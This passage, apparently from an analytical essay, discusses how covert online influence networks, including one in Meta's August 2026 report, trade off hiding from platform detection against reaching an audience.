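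Other operators have limited their own audiences more directly. Tech Policy Press' *Old Meets New in Online Influence* describes a network from India that showed its posts only to people it had befriended, and one from Iran that linked to websites that opened only in a special browser. Facebook made a similar point about disposable accounts in a 2021 report quoted by The Stack, and added that operators who only copy other people's posts never develop a distinctive voice.

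Much of this evidence comes from platforms, which have an interest in showing that their enforcement works. Operations also fail to attract an audience for other reasons, such as dull or badly translated posts. An operation that hid well and still reached a large audience might never have been discovered, so the known cases may make the trade-off between concealment and reach look stricter than it is.

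One network in Meta's August 2026 report came fairly close to having both. It operated from France and Spain, and Meta found links to freelancers who were probably working for Russians and helping to hide the network's origin. To avoid Meta's rules on political advertising, it attracted followers with patriotic ads that had no political content, then showed them political posts. About 184,200 accounts followed its pages, compared with about 1,300 for a network that Meta linked to the Social Design Agency, one of the companies behind Doppelganger.

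The network had spent around $21,400 on advertisements, so it bought its audience instead of attracting one through conspicuous posting. Some of the followers may have been fake, and Meta eventually caught the network. But the case suggests that a well-funded operator can reduce the trade-off between gaining an audience and avoiding detection.

The burden of hiding also falls mainly on operators that depend on fake accounts. Dark Clark's operators placed stories in established media and employed real researchers, so they could reach an audience without building a conspicuous set of accounts. If better detectors make fake accounts less useful, more operators may decide to pay real people.
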